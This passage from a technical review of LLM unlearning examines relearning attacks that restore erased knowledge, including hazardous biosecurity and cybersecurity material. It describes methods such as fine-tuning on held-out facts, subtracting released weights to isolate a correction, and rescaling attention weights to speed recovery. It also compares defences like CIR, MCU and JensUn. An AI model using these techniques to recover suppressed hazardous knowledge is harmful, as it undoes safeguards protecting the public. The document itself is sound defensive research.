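where V is the size of the vocabulary and H is the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures its uncertainty. The loss reaches zero once the uncertainty is 70% of its maximum, so the method stops pushing on tokens that it has already blurred enough. Between these steps it repairs damage on the retain set.

On *TOFU*, this worked very well at first. A Llama-3.2-1B model gave the forgotten answers an average probability of at most 1.5%, compared with 12% to 17% for a model never trained on those authors. The composite score, which combines forgetting with general usefulness, was about 0.8 or higher for both model sizes and all three forget sets.

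Toufikuzzaman and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models on the forget set for a single pass. BLADE's composite score fell by 69% on average, which would leave it at about 0.25. The score of PDU, its strongest competitor, fell by 61%. SimNPO also scored about 0.25 on the smaller model without any attack, when it still gave the "forgotten" answers a probability of around 85%.

This test retrained the model on the facts it was supposed to have lost, so some of the recovery may be ordinary learning. An obvious control would be to give the same single pass of training to the *TOFU* model that never saw the authors and measure how much it learns, but the paper does not report this. The researchers also ran the attack only once for each setting. The result shows that the forgetting does not last, but it does not establish that the facts were still in the model before retraining.

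The frozen matrix W₀ still contains everything the model knew, and the erasure consists entirely of the correction BA. If a developer releases the correction as a separate file, anyone can leave it out. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues mention this as an advantage because it makes deletions easy to roll back. Merging the correction into the weights removes that option, but someone with the original release could still subtract one model's weights from the other's to isolate the correction.

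*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested its own method, K-FADE, and earlier ones, and found that none withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning. K-FADE held up best when the attacker trained on Wikipedia text, but not when the attacker trained on documents related to the erased subject. Reapplying K-FADE's weight change made the model worse at WMDP's biosecurity questions again, even after an attacker had trained on the forget set. This could help a company that sells fine-tuning through its own servers, but it would not protect weights that are already public.

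Projection edits have had still less testing. A limited search found no relearning tests of projection or closed-form edits to a language model's weights, apart from Suslik and colleagues' tests of an MLP projection with and without EMBER. It found none for REVS, weight edits based on LEACE, UNLEARN, LAW, ZeroUnlearn or STAMP. The search did not cover every method by name, so such tests may exist.

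The held-out-facts test would suit a plain projection well. Replacing a down-projection W with (I − vᵥᵀ)W sets vᵀW to zero, where vᵀW is the row of numbers for how strongly each neuron writes along v. Suppose there are two neurons and the row was (2, −1) before the projection, with a positive total along v leading to "Bergen" and a negative one to "Turin". Venn's key is (1, 0.5), so her total was 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the answer was "Bergen". An Italian novelist with the key (0, 1) had a total of −1, which led to "Turin".

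After the edit, the row is (0, 0). If an attacker fine-tunes this matrix on the Italian novelist alone and the keys stay the same, gradient descent can only add multiples of that novelist's key to the row. The row might become (0, −1), which restores the Italian's answer. Venn's key then gives −0.5, so the matrix pushes her towards Turin. Training on other people's home towns cannot restore the 2 associated with her. If "Bergen" came back, the model would have to be getting it from elsewhere, such as another layer or a direction that the edit missed.

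A negative result would be harder to interpret for REVS and ROME-style edits, which make a separate change for each secret. Teaching the model to reveal one email address might leave in place the change that hides another. Deeb and Roger warn that their attack could fail in this way if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. Their attack did recover selectively suppressed birthdays, but a single training run had suppressed all of them together. For edits made one fact at a time, a convincing test would also have to try undoing each change directly, for example by deleting the largest singular components of the edited matrix.

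## Why some edits resist relearning better than others

In the held-out-facts test, fine-tuning on some of the erased facts brought back most of the others. Several later methods resist this recovery much better on the same test. The leading explanations for the difference concern where an edit changes the model, especially whether it changes directions that many facts share.

### Dominant and minor components

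*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* gives the most explicit account of why some edits resist relearning better than others. The researchers ran a forget set through Llama-3.1-8B, recorded the output of every layer's down-projection, and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which is an SVD of a set of vectors after subtracting their mean. PCA lists perpendicular directions in order of how much the vectors vary along them. A few dominant components accounted for nearly all the variance, and thousands of minor components accounted for the rest.

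Let h₀ be the vector for a token before unlearning, h₁ the vector after unlearning, and h₂ the vector after the attacker's fine-tuning. For each component v, the researchers measured

recovery = vᵀ(h₁ − h₂) / vᵀ(h₁ − h₀).

If unlearning moves the coordinate along a component v from 5 to 1 and fine-tuning moves it back to 4.6, the recovery is 3.6/4, or 90%. Gradient ascent made its largest changes along the dominant components, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of those changes but a much smaller share of the changes along minor components. The pattern was the same for NPO and RMU, and for LoRA updates with ranks from 8 to 64, so low rank alone does not protect an update from being reversed.

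The paper's formula for the recovery along a component is

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of fine-tuning steps, and c is a constant that depends on the model and the learning rate. Suppose c = 0.01. For a dominant component with σ = 10, cσ² is 1, and five steps reverse 99% of the change. For a minor component with σ = 1, five steps reverse only 5%, and reaching 99% takes about 500.

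Such a formula can be derived from a single linear layer. Suppose an edit has introduced an error into the layer's weights along some input direction, and the attacker trains the layer to reproduce its old outputs. Let σ be the size of the inputs along that direction. The gradient is proportional to σ² because σ scales both the error's effect on the output and the resulting correction to the weights. Each step of size η therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ησ². After T steps, the fraction left is (1 − ησ²)^T, which is close to exp(−ησ²T) when the steps are small.

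Extending this to a transformer requires strong assumptions. The proof assumes that the weights move so little that hidden states respond linearly, and that a step on one example shifts the hidden states of all examples by about the same amount, with no preferred direction. It also assumes that the attacker's data vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set, and that the gradients of the unlearning loss do too, apart from a little noise. The assumption about gradients is doubtful for RMU, because its target is a large fixed vector that the proof counts as part of the noise. The proof also mostly asserts the exponential form instead of deriving it. The measurements are therefore better evidence for the pattern than the theorem.

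Taken literally, the formula means that an attacker with enough time recovers everything. The researchers therefore add an argument about minor components. Let ρ be the share of a component's variance that texts on the same topic have in common. In a batch of B examples, the ratio of useful signal to noise in the gradient is about √(Bρ/(1 − ρ)). With 16 examples, the ratio is 12 when ρ is 0.9 but only 0.4 when ρ is 0.01, because the examples' gradients point in unrelated directions. When ρ is this low, fine-tuning on other facts provides little information about how to repair the missing one. But a larger batch raises the ratio unless ρ is zero, so this argument supports slow recovery better than permanent removal.

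### Leaving shared directions out of the update

Sondej and Yang (2025) had already proposed a remedy based on a similar idea in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. In Llama-3.2-1B, they found that the weight update for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for unlearning "The capital of Spain is Madrid". Most of an ordinary update is therefore common to both facts, so an attacker who retrains the model on the fact about Spain will also partly restore the one about France.

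Suppose Orla Venn's key is (10, 1, 0) and an Italian novelist's is (10, 0, 1), where the 10 reflects that both questions ask for a town. One row of weights determines how strongly the layer supports the correct town, through its dot product with the key. To make the model forget Venn's town, gradient descent subtracts a multiple of her key from the row, say 0.1 × (10, 1, 0). Support for her town falls by 10.1, and support for the Italian's falls by 10. If an attacker then trains on the Italian alone until support for the Italian's town is fully restored, the training adds about 0.099 × (10, 0, 1) to the row, which also restores 9.9 of the 10.1 lost for Venn's town.

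CIR removes the shared coordinate from the key before calculating the update, so it subtracts a multiple of (0, 1, 0). Venn's support can fall by the same 10.1 while the Italian's stays unchanged, so there is nothing for training on the Italian to repair. The held-out-facts test is harder than this example because the editor has also erased the facts the attacker trains on.

For a real weight matrix, the usual update from one token is −ηgaᵀ, where a is the input activation and g is the gradient at the matrix's output. CIR replaces it with

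ΔW = −η(P_g g)(P_a a)ᵀ.

The projection P_a removes the mean activation and the leading principal components of the activations, 24 in all, and P_g does the same for 36 components of the gradients. Sondej and Yang compute the components on the forget set and update them after each pass through it. CIR uses projection only to restrict the directions of the update, whereas the projection edits described earlier delete directions from the model.

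MLP Breaking, the loss used with CIR, lowers the dot product between each MLP's new output and its original output on the forget set. It stops at zero, where the two outputs are perpendicular.

Sondej and Yang also stop training very early. In 50 unlearning runs, they noted how far accuracy had fallen by the time the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. Fine-tuning could undo the drop in accuracy after that point, but almost none of the drop before it. Deeb and Roger allowed much more damage, which may be one reason their attacks worked so well. Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may not carry over to other models.

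On cybersecurity questions, the paper says that CIR lowered accuracy after the attack 30 times as much as the best earlier method did, while its NeurIPS abstract says six times. This ratio is unstable because the earlier methods lowered accuracy by almost nothing, so a small change in their results changes it a lot. The accuracies themselves are more useful than the ratio.

### Working in the minor components

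*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* adds a second remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). CIR filters the update, whereas MCU changes the loss. Before comparing an MLP's new output with the old one, MCU projects both away from the mean direction and the top principal components:

P(h) = h − (v₀ᵀh)v₀ − (v₁ᵀh)v₁ − … − (v_{K−1}ᵀh)v_{K−1}.

Here v₀ is the mean direction, scaled to length one, and the other K − 1 vectors are the dominant components. The loss can then fall only if the outputs change along minor components.

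The table shows results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Accuracy here means the average probability of the correct option. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6% on these questions and 65.1% on MMLU. Scores after relearning come from the held-out-facts test, with 20% of the questions held out.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
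| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 65.3% |

Relearning restored about 94% of the model's original above-chance accuracy after MLP Breaking alone, 37% with CIR, and 20% with both CIR and MCU. CIR accounts for most of the improvement, since MCU without it helped very little.

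CIR combined with SAM, a general technique for making unlearning harder to reverse, had the lowest score after relearning, although the paper describes SAM's benefits as limited. But the held-out part contains only about 40 questions, so a three-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference. CIR with MCU scored lower, which is better, than CIR with SAM on biosecurity questions (26.4% versus 31.4%) and on the dates of historical events (30.9% versus 36.9%).

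Some of the remaining accuracy may come from guessing the longest option. Sondej and Yang looked at 28 cybersecurity questions after an attack on their own model. The right answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions where the attack had raised accuracy, and in one of the other seven.

A control experiment gives the best evidence that the dominant components matter. The researchers projected out 32 directions before computing the loss, as MCU does, but varied which ones. Accuracy after relearning was 31.6% with the top directions removed, 36.9% with a middle band removed, and 37.6% with random directions removed. CIR alone gave 37.2%, so the benefit depended on removing the dominant components.

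Models treated with CIR still changed mostly along dominant components, yet they resisted relearning far better than models without it, so the share of the change that falls on dominant components can't be the whole explanation. The paper instead attributes CIR's success to the weights, where the filtered update avoids combinations of inputs and outputs that the attacker's training would correct quickly.

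### Weights that fine-tuning cannot reach

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, apply similar reasoning to individual weights. In a linear layer, the gradient for the weight from input j to output i contains the activation of input j as a factor. If the attacker's data never activate that input, fine-tuning on them can't change the weight, so an edit to it survives.

One score predicts how well an edit will last by comparing its changes with two maps of the network. One map marks weights whose inputs are more active on the forget set, and the other marks weights whose inputs are more active on the retain set. The score is high if the edit mainly changes weights marked on the first map and avoids those marked on the second. Across 30 unlearned models on TOFU, models with higher scores tended to regain less knowledge after fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of −0.78.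 The correlation was only −0.36 for the total distance that the weights had moved.

Chen and colleagues also used the score to build a method that sets the highest-ranked weights to zero. After Llama-3.2-1B was fine-tuned on retained data alone, a measure of how much forgotten text can be extracted rose from 0.099 to 0.133 with this method and from 0.105 to 0.412 with RMU. The pruned model had lower general utility before fine-tuning, scoring 0.494 compared with 0.561 for RMU. The protection should weaken if the attacker has some of the forgotten text, because that text activates the inputs in question. Chen and colleagues suggest that the principle might extend to low-rank editing, but they tested only pruning.

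Another approach spreads the update over more directions. If the gradient for a weight matrix has singular values of 10 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the weights a hundred times as far along the first pair of singular directions as along the second. In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) replace both values with 1, so the weights move equally far along both pairs. They report that such updates reduce recovery under relearning attacks. This fits the idea that changes in minor directions last longer, although they derived the method from an argument about the scale of a transformer's inputs and outputs. An attacker could presumably use the same kind of update to undo the changes in minor directions faster.

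### What this might mean for truncated edits

Fine-tuning may undo an edit made through a truncated pseudoinverse of the unembedding matrix U quickly or slowly, depending on which directions the truncation keeps. Truncation keeps the directions that U stretches most, whereas the recovery formula predicts the fastest recovery along the directions in which hidden states vary most. These can be different directions. Suppose hidden states have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and U stretches the first by 0.1 and the second by 5. Keeping only the largest singular value confines the edit to the second direction, where the formula predicts slow recovery. If U instead stretched the first by 5 and the second by 0.1, the edit would be confined to the first direction, and fine-tuning should quickly reverse it.

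Truncation could still make an edit easier to undo. The full pseudoinverse gives extra weight to directions that U barely responds to, and truncation deletes them. If hidden states also vary little along those directions, truncation would remove the part of the edit most likely to survive fine-tuning. None of the studies above measured whether hidden states vary little along them.

The claim that truncated edits are easy to undo is therefore a conjecture. One could test it by making several versions of an edit, each through a different band of U's singular values, and adjusting their strength until they all hide the target equally well. One could then measure the variance of the hidden states along each band and run the held-out-facts test. If the conjecture is right, recovery should increase with the variance.

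AlphaEdit needs the same test for the opposite reason. The preserved keys have little component along the input directions it edits, so fine-tuning on ordinary text should have little effect along those directions. But an attacker's facts about other novelists might produce keys that have a larger component along them.

### A refusal that survives fine-tuning

JensUn is the strongest evidence that unlearning need not be superficial when it trains only the output. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer "No idea" to the questions it should forget and to match the original model's predictions on everything else. The method doesn't try to find minor components or filter out shared ones. In the patching tests described earlier, training a model to say "I don't know" left most of the knowledge in its hidden states, so one would expect a short fine-tuning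 run to undo JensUn as well.

What sets JensUn apart is how it measures the distance to the target. The usual choice is KL divergence. JensUn uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½KL(P, M) + ½KL(Q, M).

The difference between KL divergence and JSD matters most at the start of training, when the model gives the refusal a very low probability q. The total size of the gradient on the logits is 2(1 − q) with KL divergence and q(1 − q)log((1 + q)/q) with JSD. For q = 0.001, these are about 2.0 and 0.007. KL divergence therefore produces large updates from the first step, before the retain loss counteracts them, and damages the model. JSD starts with small updates, and because it has an upper limit, the editor can continue training for longer.

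Singh and colleagues tested this on 100 questions about five fairly obscure historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. The answers are names, dates and places, which are hard to guess. A fact counted as remembered if the model gave it in response to any of many rewordings of the question, with or without other solved questions in the prompt. By this measure, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct knew 76% of the answers before unlearning. The table shows what it knew after 400 steps of unlearning, and after further fine-tuning on either unrelated facts or the retain set, which covers neighbouring topics.

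| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated facts | After neighbouring topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL divergence | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The length of training mattered a great deal for JensUn. After only 200 steps, fine-tuning on neighbouring topics brought accuracy back to 23%. Doubling the number of steps made almost no difference for GradDiff and KL divergence.

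JensUn also resisted relearning well when the attacker had some of the erased facts. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on two of the five topics and tested it on the other three. The model then answered 3 of the 60 held-out questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. In a separate test on the Salem topic, training on 10 of the 20 questions recovered one of the other ten. Rounding the weights of the 400-step model to 8 or 4 bits recovered nothing.

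Nine answers out of 60 is 15%, well below the original 76% but probably too many for guessing, so some knowledge probably remained. The main attacks used a single learning rate. A wider search defeated RepNoise and might defeat JensUn too. The model may also have learned to refuse so consistently that this kind of training doesn't undo the refusal, even though the answers remain in its hidden states. Probing or transplanting those hidden states could settle this, but Singh and colleagues did neither.

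JensUn does not refute the recovery formula either, because nobody has measured which components it changes. It fits Sondej and Yang's broader claim that gentle edits last longer, but only loosely, since accuracy on retained questions fell from 60.1% to 56.0%. PARS, which trains a model against its own probes, also reduced relearning on news text without targeting minor components, so there seems to be more than one way to make an edit last.

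### Zero information and fast recovery

Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed if the edited weights have zero mutual information with it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that an edit meeting this standard need not be slow to reverse.

Their counterexample has one weight. The input X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the correct answer Y equals X, and the model outputs aX. The developer releases it with a = 0. The output is then always zero, so it reveals nothing about Y, and even a perfect probe could only guess. An attacker who fine-tunes the model minimises

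½(aX − Y)² = ½(a − 1)²,

because X² is always 1. At a = 0 the slope is −1, so one gradient step of size 1 sets a to 1, and the model answers every question correctly. The weights can be equally free of information about the attacker's data, for example if the developer trained the rest of the model on unrelated text and never changed a. Any guarantee based only on how much information remains therefore has to allow for recovery in a single step.

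In this example the attacker's data supply the missing information, so the model learns the rule from scratch. A single example with X = 1 also teaches it the right answer for X = −1. The held-out-facts test excludes such cases by using independent facts. The theorem is more troubling for skills and hazardous subjects, where an attacker can get training data elsewhere and only wants to save time.

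Resistance to relearning can also depend on which zero-information model the developer releases. Suppose a model with weights a and b outputs abX. The output is zero at both (a, b) = (0, 1) and (0, 0). From (0, 1), one gradient step leads to (1, 1), which gives perfect answers. At (0, 0), both gradients are zero, so training never changes the weights, although an attacker could get it started by adding a small random change to them.

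Attackers can also change how fast a model learns without changing its behaviour. Attention scores depend on the product of queries and keys, so multiplying the query weights by some number and dividing the key weights by the same number changes the gradients but leaves every output unchanged. Rosati and colleagues did this to a small BERT model after erasing a classification task from it. In a single run with a factor of 32, the number of steps needed to recover the task fell from 280 to 25. A language model trained on filtered data had also seemed to resist fine-tuning, and they found that rescaling could remove or reverse this effect.

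The formula 1 − exp(−cσ²T) describes how quickly plain gradient descent repairs each direction of the model as released. It may not hold for an attacker who rescales the weights or picks a different optimiser, because either can change those speeds.

Developers can also slow relearning without removing information. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on a corpus without medical text and interleaved steps of gradient ascent to suppress medical knowledge. At one billion parameters, these models needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as models trained with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model on medical papers. If the rescaling results also apply to these models, some of this resistance may depend on the form in which the developer releases the weights.
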